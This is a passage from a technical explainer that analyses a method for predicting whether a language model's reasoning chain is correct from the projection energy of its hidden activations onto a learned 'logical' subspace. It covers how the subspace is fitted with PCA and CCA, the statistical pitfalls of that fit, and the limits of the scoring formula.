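# Predicting whether a reasoning chain is correct from the projection of hidden activations onto a learned subspace

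## What is being predicted, and from what?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When a problem takes several steps, the model usually writes out some reasoning before its final answer. Researchers call this reasoning the chain of thought, or simply the chain. A reader without an answer key can't always tell whether a chain ends in the right answer, so researchers look for other signs of correctness.

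One place to look for signs of correctness is in the model's hidden activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every token. In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) used proofs written both in English and in logical notation to pick out a small part of the activation space. They then measured how much of each activation falls in that part as the model reasons. Chains that end in the right answer tend to score a little higher on this measure. A randomly chosen correct chain outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one about 64% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.64), compared with 50% by chance.

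### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

That figure comes from Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight model with about eight billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and a token covers just under four characters of English on average. A common short word is typically one token, and a made-up word probably splits into several.

The model starts by looking up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. The vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector on its own. Each part computes a new vector of the same size and adds it to the existing one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream.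 They describe it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it.

The hidden activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ is this running total just after layer $\ell$. In a notation close to that of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks,

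$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right),$$

where $h_t^{(0)}$ is the vector from the initial lookup, and $a_t^{(k)}$ and $m_t^{(k)}$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ add. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention moves information between positions, so $h_t^{(\ell)}$ can hold much more than the identity of token $t$. The activation at the word "so" may contain traces of the premises, the steps already written and the conclusion about to come. It is therefore at least plausible that the activations carry some information about correctness. A chain of 200 tokens produces 200 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about 26 million, and any score for the chain has to reduce these to one.

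### Subspaces and projections

Fang and colleagues reduce the hidden activations mostly by projecting them onto a subspace. A three-dimensional example shows how this works. An arrow starts in the corner of a room and ends in the air. The floor is a two-dimensional subspace of the room. If a lamp shines straight down, the arrow's shadow on the floor is its orthogonal projection. The tip of the shadow is the point on the floor closest to the tip of the arrow.

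If the arrow runs 3 metres along one wall, 4 along the other and 12 up, its length is 13 metres, since 9 + 16 + 144 = 169. Its shadow on the floor keeps only the 3 and the 4, so the shadow's length is 5 metres. By Pythagoras, the arrow's squared length (169) is the shadow's squared length (25) plus the squared height (144). So about 15% of the arrow's squared length lies in the floor. That share would be 100% for an arrow lying flat and zero for one pointing straight up.

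Any flat sheet through the starting corner is also a subspace, even if it tilts, and so is any straight line through that corner. In 4,096 dimensions, a $k$-dimensional subspace can be described by $k$ vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection of $h$ onto the subspace is $UU^{\top}h$. Fang and colleagues use $k = 32$, less than 1% of the available dimensions, and fit a separate subspace at every layer.

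A subspace may carry meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, layers can send different information to different later layers by storing it in different subspaces, where it stays until some layer removes it. They also observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 4,096 coordinates are therefore not special, and a subspace that doesn't align with them is as natural a place to look as one that does. Barez and colleagues list a stronger idea, that single directions represent single concepts, among the field's core hypotheses, none of which they consider rigorously proven.

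Activations can be projected onto any subspace, whether or not it is meaningful. Fang and colleagues call theirs a logical subspace because activations for the English and symbolic versions of the same proof correlate most there. It is an empirical question whether the subspace contains logic or something else that the two versions share.

### The task: invented animals and short proofs

The test questions come from PrOntoQA, a question generator that Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built in order to check a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Here is a small example, adapted from one that Fang and colleagues give. The premises are "All flurps are red", "All red things are warm" and "Mip is a flurp". The question is whether Mip is warm, true or false. The same proof has a verbal and a symbolic form:

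| Verbal proof | Symbolic proof |
|---|---|
| Mip is a flurp. | `flurp(Mip)` |
| All flurps are red. | `![X]:(flurp(X) => red(X))` |
| So Mip is red. | `red(Mip)` |
| All red things are warm. | `![X]:(red(X) => warm(X))` |
| So Mip is warm. | `warm(Mip)` |

The sign `![X]` means "for every X". Both "so" lines apply modus ponens, the rule that "every F is G" and "a is F" together imply "a is G". Every PrOntoQA proof uses only this rule, and the number of hops is the number of times it is applied. Mip's question has two hops. Fang and colleagues generated 2,000 questions with five hops each and set 500 aside for testing.

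The generator creates a random hierarchy of concepts, picks a starting point and moves up the hierarchy for the required number of hops. It then turns the hierarchy into premises and the path into a proof. For the question, it randomly uses either the conclusion or its negation, with equal probability, so "true" and "false" are equally likely to be the correct answer.

Saparov and He used nonsense nouns such as "flurp" so that a model could not rely on facts from its training. When they used real concepts arranged as they are in the real world, the model InstructGPT did much better, evidently because it could draw on such facts. They also had to remove a shortcut. Only one premise in Mip's question mentions warmth, and it says that something *is* warm, so a model could answer "true" without following the argument. InstructGPT scored almost perfectly on questions with this flaw. The generator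 therefore adds a distractor, a sentence such as "Every glorp is not warm" about some unconnected concept.

### Correct chains and valid chains

A chain is *correct* if its final answer matches the reference answer, and *valid* if every step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. A chain can be correct but invalid. Suppose a model reasons that Mip is a flurp, that all warm things are flurps, and that Mip is therefore warm. It answers "true", which matches the reference answer. But the second step doesn't follow from the premises, and even if it were true, Mip could be a flurp without being warm.

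Fang and colleagues label chains by the final answer only. They prompt the model to end with a line giving the truth value, then compare that line with the reference. If no answer appears within 1,024 tokens, the chain counts as incorrect. The incorrect group therefore includes both chains that reach a false conclusion and chains that run out of tokens, and the latter may contain no invalid step. Saparov and He found that in their best model's incorrect proofs, the first departure from the reference proof was most often a *misleading* step, meaning a valid step that leads away from the goal.

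It is not rare for a flawed reasoning chain to reach the right answer. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), people checked the individual steps of 437 chains from ten models and marked a step as unfaithful if the supplied text neither stated nor entailed it. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer (47.3% on the deductive questions). The chains were hard cases, chosen because automatic judges disagreed about them, so the figure probably doesn't carry over to ordinary chains.

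*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) offers two explanations for why a model can reach the right answer in mathematics after disconnected reasoning: it may have memorised the answer, or the range of possible answers may be so narrow that loose reasoning reaches the right one by luck. PrOntoQA's invented nouns largely rule out memorisation, but its questions have only two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time.

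Llama-3.1-8B answered 70.6% of the test questions correctly. If it properly derived the answers to some questions and flipped a coin on the rest, it would have derived about 41% and guessed another 29% correctly, so about two in five of its correct chains would be lucky. A perfect detector of valid chains would then reach an AUC of only about 0.79 against these labels, because it would rank the lucky chains no higher than the incorrect ones. The real share of lucky chains may be far smaller, since this rough calculation ignores chains that never reach an answer. Fang and colleagues do not measure that share, and they name the checking of intermediate steps as future work.

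Some evidence suggests that a correct final answer is a fair proxy for sound reasoning. Across 48 experiments, Saparov and He found that the share of correct answers tracked the share of acceptable proofs quite closely when they accepted proofs with skipped steps and a somewhat wider set of deduction rules. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) also reports a positive correlation between correct reasoning and correct conclusions, in models from 2023 and 2024 tested on PrOntoQA. But the agreement in Saparov and He's data is between averages over hundreds of questions, so it is much weaker evidence about individual chains, which a correctness score has to distinguish.

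### Where to look for signs of correctness

A predictor can use hidden activations or the model's output, which includes token probabilities, stated confidence, chain length, and agreement among several chains sampled for the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) groups length and token confidence under "surface features" and examines what hidden states add to them, a sensible comparison for any internal score. Surface features can mislead, though. In one PrOntoQA question that Saparov and He reproduce, InstructGPT gave a wrong proof a higher average probability per token than the right one (roughly 98% against 95%).

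The remaining option is a verifier, a separate procedure that judges the answer or its steps. It can be a proof checker, a reward model (a model trained to grade responses) or a second language model. Proof checking is rarely feasible for ordinary prose, but PrOntoQA's grammar is simple enough that Saparov and He's program can translate each sentence of a chain back into logic and test whether it follows from what came before.

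Methods that use hidden activations differ in the information they need beforehand. To build a *supervised probe*, a researcher labels many chains as correct or incorrect and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind learns one weight per coordinate and adds up the weighted coordinates. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Cencerrado and colleagues in which such a probe used the activation right after the question, before the model began its answer, and predicted success on trivia questions better than chance. Success on mathematical reasoning was harder to predict.

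A *label-free score* needs no such marks. The score of Fang and colleagues is label-free, and they call it "unsupervised". The method still needs worked solutions, because they fit the subspace on 1,000 questions with a reference proof in both forms, but it doesn't use information about which of the model's own chains succeeded.

With or without labels, a successful prediction shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use what a probe finds, and that the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property of interest.

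One advantage of an internal signal is that once the subspace has been learned, researchers can compute the score without a reference answer. They can therefore score a chain for a question that nobody has solved, even before the chain is finished. They still need reference answers to measure how well the score predicts correctness. Computing the score also requires access to the activations, which the companies behind closed models generally don't provide.

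The method also adds little computation, because the model already produces the activations. Finding a vector's coordinates in a 32-dimensional subspace takes 32 × 4,096 multiplications, or about 131,000 per token at one layer, whereas generating the token takes on the order of eight billion. When Fang and colleagues also altered the activations during generation, Llama-3.1-8B slowed from 179 to 176 tokens per second. A common output-based alternative, sampling three chains and taking the majority answer, triples the computation.

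## How is the subspace learned, and what does it contain?

Fang and colleagues learn the subspace from 1,000 PrOntoQA questions, using the verbal and symbolic proofs that the question generator supplies. They run Llama-3.1-8B on both forms of each proof and record its hidden activations, without generating text or updating the model's weights. They then use linear algebra to compute a subspace for each layer from these activations.

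### From proofs to a subspace

Each input consists of premises and a question, both in English, and a proof. The proof is in English in the verbal version and in logical notation in the symbolic version. Fang and colleagues average the activations over only the proof tokens, which gives one vector of 4,096 numbers for each version of a proof. The vectors for the 1,000 proofs form the rows of two tables, $X$ for the verbal versions and $Y$ for the symbolic ones, and row $i$ of both tables belongs to the same question.

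Fang and colleagues then compress each table by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. They keep just enough directions to account for 98% of the variance, but don't report how many that is. A thousand rows can vary around their mean in at most 999 directions, so each proof is now a list of at most 999 numbers, and probably far fewer.

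Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds patterns that rise and fall together in the two compressed tables, producing 32 directions for the verbal table and 32 for the symbolic one. Fang and colleagues keep only the verbal directions, which makes sense because the chains they later score are in English.

Finally, they translate these directions back into the model's own coordinates. If the columns of $V_X$ are the PCA directions and the columns of $A$ are the 32 CCA directions, then

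$$W = V_X A$$

has 32 columns of 4,096 numbers each. These columns generally don't have length 1 or meet at right angles. A QR decomposition replaces them with 32 columns that do, without changing the subspace they span. The new columns form the matrix $U$, and $P = UU^{\top}$ projects any activation onto the logical subspace.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of compressing activations first and then correlating them. They used it to compare layers and networks that had processed the same images, and kept 99% of the variance when compressing. They compressed first because many low-variance directions in a network are mostly noise, and CCA alone can't identify which directions matter to a layer. In one image classifier, keeping only 25 of the resulting directions in a 512-neuron layer preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy. Fang and colleagues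 instead apply the method to one network, given two different texts about the same question.

### How canonical correlation analysis works

The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936. It takes two tables with matching rows and forms a weighted sum of the columns in each, with weights $a$ for the first table and $b$ for the second. It chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

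$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\; \frac{a^{\top} C_{XY}\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\top} C_{XX}\, a}\;\sqrt{b^{\top} C_{YY}\, b}}$$

Here $C_{XX}$ and $C_{YY}$ hold the covariances within each table, and $C_{XY}$ holds those between the tables. The fraction is the Pearson correlation between the two sums. CCA then finds the next-best pair of weights whose sums don't correlate with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it has as many pairs as required.

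Suppose there are four proofs, and each version of a proof has just two coordinates. Proofs 1 and 2 are about Mip, and proofs 3 and 4 are about Polly.

| Proof | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_1 - y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mip) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (Mip) | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 (Polly) | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 (Polly) | −4 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

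No single verbal coordinate predicts a symbolic one well. The correlation between $x_1$ and $y_1$ is 0.1, and the other three pairs are uncorrelated. But the differences $x_1 - x_2$ and $y_1 - y_2$ match perfectly, so CCA gives both tables the weights 1 and −1. These differences capture what the two versions share, which in this case is the name.

The shared signal varies only between 1 and −1, while the coordinates vary between 4 and −4. CCA divides by the spread of each sum, so the signal's small size doesn't affect it, but it does affect PCA. In this example, the first PCA direction accounts for 97.4% of the variance in each table. A cutoff of 98% keeps both directions, but a cutoff of 97% would keep only the first, and the best remaining correlation would be 0.03. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) point out in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small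 sample support* that the components with the most variance aren't necessarily the ones that correlate across datasets.

### The risk of spurious correlations

Almost any numbers would have produced a perfect correlation in this example, because it has only four proofs and two coordinates per version. After we subtract the means, a coordinate can vary in only three dimensions across the four proofs. The two verbal coordinates span a plane in that space, and the two symbolic coordinates span another. Two planes through the same point in three dimensions always share a line, which produces the perfect correlation.

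When there are fewer samples than coordinates in the two tables combined, some of the correlations are exactly 1 whatever the data. With 1,000 proofs, this would happen if PCA kept more than 500 directions per table. The correlations can still be misleading with fewer directions. Song and colleagues simulated 200 samples with 20 coordinates per table, where only three pairs of signals were truly correlated, and the estimated correlations for the other pairs were far too high.

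That simulation had five samples per coordinate, counting both tables. Fang and colleagues would have the same ratio if PCA kept 100 directions per table. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) report in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* that five is also typical of studies that relate brain scans to behaviour. They found that with too few samples, CCA overestimates the correlations and gives unreliable directions. The unreliable directions matter more here because they define the subspace. In their data, about 1,000 people were too few for stable results, but 20,000 were enough.

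In an extreme case from psychiatry, *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* describes an attempt to replicate a finding that linked brain connectivity to symptoms. The first two correlations were 0.99 and 0.98 but dropped to roughly zero on held-out patients. The original analysis had only about 1.3 subjects per variable.

Fang and colleagues' estimates are probably more reliable. Helmer and colleagues found that the errors shrink faster when the true correlation is strong, and two versions of a proof about the same invented animals should correlate strongly. More importantly, the average canonical correlation that Fang and colleagues measured on 500 held-out proofs was still high in many layers, so the subspace as a whole can't be a product of chance.

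But an average can hide some bad directions among the 32. Song and colleagues prove that keeping more PCA directions raises every estimated correlation, and they regard fixed-percentage cutoffs as rules of thumb that work only in specific scenarios. The number of reliable directions may also be limited. When Fang and colleagues used the subspace to steer the model, accuracy was 75.4% with 32 directions and 71.0% with 64. They suspect the extra directions are noisier.

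### What the two versions share

If the correlations are real, the subspace contains something that the verbal and symbolic versions have in common. Fang and colleagues hope that this is the reasoning, independent of how it is written. But CCA uses only the differences between proofs, because subtracting the mean removes anything that is the same in all 1,000. The logical form of these proofs hardly varies, since every proof has five hops and every hop uses modus ponens.

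The content varies between proofs. One concerns Polly, wumpuses and being snowy, and another concerns Max, tumpuses and being sour. These words occur in both the English and symbolic versions of a proof, since the symbolic notation reuses the English nouns and adjectives as predicates. The word lists that Fang and colleagues used to analyse PrOntoQA-style proofs contain only nine names, 38 invented nouns and 45 properties, so the same words recur, including in held-out proofs. Telling nine names apart can take up to eight dimensions, a quarter of the subspace.

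The two inputs also overlap because the English premises and question come before the proof in both. Fang and colleagues leave these tokens out of the average, but attention can carry information from them into the proof tokens. For ProofWriter, another set of deduction problems, they write the facts in logical notation too, which removes some of this overlap, but the names and predicates remain.

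A high correlation between the versions is weak evidence of shared reasoning, because shared vocabulary would be enough to produce it. The subspace could still contain logic, since the model may well represent Polly's properties in the same directions it uses to reason about them.

### The answer in the fitting data

In Fang and colleagues' example inputs, both versions end with the same English sentence, "The query is True." For half of the questions, the last word should be "False". If the average over proof tokens includes this sentence, the two tables share a signal unrelated to translating English into logic. The sentence is only a few tokens long, so it would change the average very little, but CCA can pick up a small signal if PCA retains it.

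Fang and colleagues don't state whether the average includes the sentence. If it doesn't, the sentence can't affect the average, because each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The model could still work out the answer before reaching the end, because the question comes first and the last line of the proof determines the answer.

Fang and colleagues deliberately included the label in the data for FOLIO, a benchmark that pairs short English stories with translations into first-order logic and asks whether a hypothesis is true, false or uncertain. FOLIO has no reference proofs, so they used the premises and hypothesis in English and in logic, and added the English sentence "The hypothesis is [label]." to both versions. They fitted the FOLIO subspaces on 951 such pairs. Steering with these subspaces improved accuracy even though the pairs contain no derivations, so the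 subspaces can be useful without being fitted on the steps of a proof.

The score is still label-free because these labels belong to the questions, not to the model's own chains, and Fang and colleagues never supply them at test time. But one of the 32 directions may represent the verdict "true" or "false" rather than the reasoning that leads to it.

### What Fang and colleagues found inside

To see what the subspace responds to, Fang and colleagues measured each token's projection energy, the share of its activation's squared length that lies in the subspace. They sorted tokens into categories with a word list and averaged the energy within each category.

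In both Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Phi-3-Mini, names and invented nouns had the highest average energy, followed by structural words and forms of "to be". Negations and quantifiers had less, but clearly more than zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that most of the energy goes to who the proof is about and what properties or relations hold.

The categories are rough. "Quantifier" covers "every" and "all", but also "a" and "an", which add little to the logic of a sentence such as "Polly is a wumpus". "Structure" includes "and" and "or" together with "the", "query", "true" and "false", so it contains almost every word of the closing sentence. For this analysis, Fang and colleagues fitted a separate subspace on 5,000 new proofs, generated with an option for composed rules. These proofs seem to involve more than modus ponens, because the word list includes "assume" and "contradicts". The subspace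 used for the correctness score may therefore divide its energy somewhat differently among the categories.

Fang and colleagues then examined each of the 32 directions. Some respond mainly to names and nouns, others to quantifiers or negation, and others to connectives and concluding phrases. The pattern is similar across layers and in both models. This is their best evidence from inside the subspace that it represents logical structure. However, they rescaled each direction before comparing the categories, so a direction with very little energy can look as specialised as one with a lot.

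They also measured how well the two versions align at each layer, using the average canonical correlation on held-out proofs. In every model they tested, this correlation starts high, falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. They suggest that the middle layers encode information in a more task-specific way.

The dip is surprising because other studies found that representations of different notations converge in the middle layers. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that English and computer code share a representation in intermediate layers. For example, after a comma in a Python list, Llama 2's activations come close to the English word "and" before the last layers turn them into Python. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), renaming a program's variables had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B's activations between layers 8 and 15. These studies measured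 similarity differently, so they don't directly contradict the dip.

Shared vocabulary could explain at least why the correlation starts high. In the first few layers, an activation still mostly reflects its own token, and "Polly" is the same name in both versions. As the layers mix in more context, the words matter less and the correlation could fall. Shared vocabulary wouldn't explain why the correlation recovers near the end, where the activations for both versions may be converging on the same verdict.

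### Is the subspace logical?

Directions that respond to negation or quantifiers show that the subspace separates kinds of words, which a part-of-speech tagger can also do without drawing any inferences. To follow an argument, a model has to represent how the argument's statements depend on each other, and averaging activations over all the tokens of a proof may not preserve those dependencies well.

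Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, had GPT-5 write out 30 argument structures for 20 topics in four languages, then averaged the last-layer activations over each step. In Llama 3 8B, the average similarity between these activations was 0.74 for arguments in the same language, 0.34 for those on the same topic and 0.31 for those with the same logical structure. When they compared the change in activations from one step to the next, similarity was highest for arguments with the same logical structure, at 0.15, against 0.07 for language and 0.06 for topic. In a small Qwen model, putting the steps in random order left the similarity between activations largely intact but reduced the similarity between changes to almost nothing.

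Fang and colleagues average over the whole proof, which discards these changes between steps. CCA might still find a faint trace of logical structure in the averages, as it did with the faint signal in the four-proof example, but only if the structure varied between proofs. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) also finds little logical structure in averaged activations. It tests whether the vector for a combined reasoning step is close to the sum of its parts plus a fixed shift. Averaged last-layer activations scored 0.363, while an encoder trained to represent logic scored 0.910.

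A stricter test of whether a subspace is "logical" is to remove it and see which abilities disappear. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) ran this test in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, on subspaces of one or two dimensions that they had learned by a different method. Removing them reduced the models' accuracy at judging simple arguments to chance, even when the arguments used made-up words, but hardly affected arithmetic or factual knowledge. Near the end of one network, however, a subspace learned in the same way controlled whether the model answered "1" or "2", whatever the question was about. Fang and colleagues did not run a removal test. Their evidence that their subspace has a specific function is that steering with it improved results on other logic benchmarks and left a commonsense benchmark almost unchanged.

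On this evidence, it is still a hypothesis that the subspace is "logical". More cautiously, it contains what the verbal and symbolic versions of a proof share, and much of that appears to be who and what the proof is about. Pairing proofs that have the same structure but different names and predicates would be one way to separate logical structure from subject matter, because shared vocabulary couldn't then produce the correlation. The texts of Zhou and colleagues would allow this, although their 30 structures can differ from each other in at most 29 directions, slightly fewer than the 32 that Fang and colleagues use.

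## How is a whole chain turned into one number?

Fang and colleagues score a chain by taking each token's hidden activation at one layer, measuring how much of it lies in the logical subspace, and averaging the results. The formula's built-in choices about what counts as a signal affect what the score can detect.

### The formula

Let $r$ be an activation, and let the 32 columns of $U$ span the subspace at that layer. The projection energy of $r$ is

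$$E(r) = \frac{\|U^{\top} r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

The vector $U^{\top}r$ contains the activation's 32 coordinates in the subspace. Its squared length equals that of the projection $UU^{\top}r$ because the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The energy is therefore the share from the room example, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between the activation and the subspace.

If $u_j$ is column $j$ of $U$, the energy splits into one contribution per direction:

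$$E(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{32} \frac{(u_j^{\top} r)^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

The correctness score uses only the sum of these contributions. For a chain of $T$ tokens, the mean projection energy at layer $\ell$ is

$$S^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E\big(h_t^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The average covers the tokens of the model's own reasoning and leaves out the question. A chain gets a separate score at each layer.

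Suppose a chain has three tokens, the activations have three coordinates, and the subspace is again the floor:

| Activation | Squared length in the floor | Total squared length | Projection energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 12) | 25 | 169 | 0.148 |
| (−3, −4, 12) | 25 | 169 | 0.148 |
| (6, 8, 0) | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The mean projection energy of this chain is 0.432.

### What the score can't distinguish

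Doubling an activation doesn't change its energy, so (6, 8, 24) scores 0.148, just like (3, 4, 12). Without the division, scores from different layers or models wouldn't be comparable, because activations differ greatly in length. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the average activation length in a Llama model grew by a factor of 8.8 over the five layers it examined, and that activations in two other models were 5 to 20 times longer than Llama's.

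But dividing by the total length also makes the energy depend on the part of the activation outside the subspace. The arrow (3, 4, 24) has the same shadow as (3, 4, 12), but its energy is 0.042. So one chain can score lower than another even if their activations are identical within the subspace.

The projection's direction doesn't affect the score either. The projections of (3, 4, 12) and (−3, −4, 12) point in opposite directions, but both activations score 0.148. So does (5, 0, 12), whose projection has the same length but a different direction. This is partly useful for predicting correctness. If one direction represents the verdict, with positive values for "true" and negative values for "false", a score that favoured either verdict wouldn't help, because each is right for half of the questions. But correct chains might lie on one side of the subspace and incorrect chains equally far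 out on the other. Their energies would then be the same, even though a supervised probe could separate them perfectly.

The sum weights all 32 directions equally, although CCA finds them in order of correlation, from strongest to weakest. A direction along which the activations are large still contributes more to the sum. The energy measures only this size, which CCA disregards when it picks directions.

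In the four-proof example, the difference $x_1 - x_2$, which distinguished Mip from Polly, has the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the squared projection onto it is 0.5 for every proof. Dividing by the total squared length gives an energy of 0.02 for proofs 1 and 4, and 0.038 for proofs 2 and 3. Each pair contains one proof about Mip and one about Polly, so the energy doesn't distinguish the names, even though CCA found the direction that does. The energy varies only because of the other direction, which CCA didn't select.

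*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses a similar squared projection but weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. This worked slightly better than equal weights in their experiments.

The mean doesn't depend on the order of the token energies. Attention gives each activation some information about the preceding text, so the order of the reasoning isn't entirely lost. But a short error can barely change the mean. If 190 tokens have an energy of 0.05 and the ten tokens of one fatal step have an energy of 0.01, the mean is 0.048, compared with 0.05 for a chain without the error.

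*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) assumes that an error locally disturbs how the activations move from step to step, so its method averages within steps but keeps the steps separate. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) addresses the same problem for token probabilities. One of its measures uses only the least confident stretch of the chain, and another uses only the final part. Taking the lowest stretch of projection energy would give the flawed chain a score of 0.01 instead of 0.048. Fang and colleagues report results only for the mean.

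The mean would work better if errors had lasting effects, because an early error could then lower the energy of most of the chain. Every later token depends on the mistaken step, which is why *Where Does Reasoning Break?* labels all steps after the first error as incorrect. The mean also depends on the mix of words, since names and nouns have more energy than other tokens.

### What counts as a high score?

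A natural reference level is the energy of a vector that points in a random direction. Scale the vector to length 1, so that its 4,096 squared coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry, each has an expected value of 1/4,096, and any 32 of them together have an expected value of

$$\frac{k}{D} = \frac{32}{4{,}096} \approx 0.008.$$

*Elementary Proof of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* uses this fact to show that the energy rarely strays far from $k/D$. *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) includes a proof that the energy follows a beta distribution with parameters $k/2$ and $(D-k)/2$. Its standard deviation here is about 0.002, so a random activation would seldom have an energy above 0.014. An energy of 0.148 would be extremely unlikely for a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, although it is low in the room, where the floor makes up two of only three dimensions and the reference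 level is 2/3.

The AUC depends only on how chains rank, so the reference level doesn't affect it. High energy relative to that level doesn't show that the subspace is important to the model, because real activations don't point in random directions.

One reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the vectors individual layers add to Llama's residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. If activations varied equally over 500 to 800 dimensions and not at all elsewhere, any 32-dimensional subspace within that region would have an expected energy of 0.04 to 0.064, five to eight times the random level, even if it had nothing to do with logic. Fang and colleagues' subspace probably lies in such a region, since PCA discards the directions with the least variance before CCA starts.

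A single coordinate can also dominate a token's energy. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes values at least about 1,000 times larger than the median, in a handful of fixed coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, the median is 0.2 and the largest values are roughly 2,000, about 10,000 times larger. The square of 2,000 is 4 million, while the squares of the other 4,095 coordinates would add up to 164 if each were 0.2. The energy of such a token would depend almost entirely on the angle between that one coordinate's axis and the subspace.

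This extreme case is probably rare in the chains that Fang and colleagues scored. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of their model, massive activations occur at the token that marks the beginning of the text, but not at full stops. That token comes before the question, so it isn't part of the chain. Anyone applying the score to another model would have to check this again, because *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes massive activations as pervasive.

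Milder outliers are harder to avoid. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the same few coordinates have unusually large values at every token position, not only at the start. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens. Projection energy is a squared cosine, so a few dimensions can dominate it too.

### The shared mean vector

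Activations also tend to point in a common direction, because their average vector is large and changes little from one text to the next. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave Mistral-7B similar prompts describing demographic groups and found that the average activation was 0.95 times as long as a typical single activation. If all the activations were equally long, the average vector would account for about 90% of their squared length.

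The texts don't have to be so alike. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average activation for each token in the vocabulary. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the distance from one of these averages to their common centre was typically only 0.6 to 0.7 times the distance from that centre to zero.

Fang and colleagues subtract the mean when they fit the subspace, but the energy formula uses the raw activations. In the room example, the activations (3, 4, 12) and (−3, −4, 12) have the mean (0, 0, 12). Subtracting it leaves (3, 4, 0) and (−3, −4, 0), which lie entirely in the floor, so both energies rise from 0.148 to 1. The raw energy is low because the activations share a large component outside the subspace, even though they differ only within it.

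The mean can also lie partly inside the subspace, and then the sign matters after all. Write an activation as $\mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\delta$ is the deviation from it. The numerator of the energy becomes

$$\|U^{\top}\mu\|^2 + 2\,(U^{\top}\mu)^{\top}(U^{\top}\delta) + \|U^{\top}\delta\|^2.$$

The middle term is positive if the deviation points the same way as the mean within the subspace, and negative if it points the opposite way. Suppose the mean is 10 along one direction, and "true" and "false" shift it by +1 and −1. The squared projections are then 121 and 81, so "true" gets much more energy than "false". The score then behaves partly like a linear probe along the mean, a direction nobody chose for its relation to logic or correctness.

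A centred version would replace $r$ with $r - \mu$ in both the numerator and the denominator. Centring can change such measures drastically. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), it reduced the average cosine similarity between clusters of activations in a small model from 0.362 to 0.002. It is less clear that centring would improve a correctness score. Robbani compared the distances between demographic groups' activations with the differences between those groups' answers to real surveys. Centring raised the correlation across all groups from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of group he measured. Fang and colleagues don't report a centred score, although it would be easy to compute from the same activations.

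### Is the average energy a fraction of variance?

Fang and colleagues interpret the average energy along a direction as an estimate of the fraction of the tokens' total variance that the direction explains. The mean projection energy, which is the sum of these averages over the 32 directions, would then estimate the fraction explained by the whole subspace. This interpretation holds only under two conditions.

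To calculate an overall share, one would normally add up the squared lengths before dividing. For the three-token chain, this gives (25 + 25 + 100) / (169 + 169 + 100) = 150/438, or 0.342, compared with a mean energy of 0.432. In general,

$$\frac{\sum_t \|U^{\top} r_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|r_t\|^2} = \frac{\sum_t \|r_t\|^2\, E(r_t)}{\sum_t \|r_t\|^2},$$

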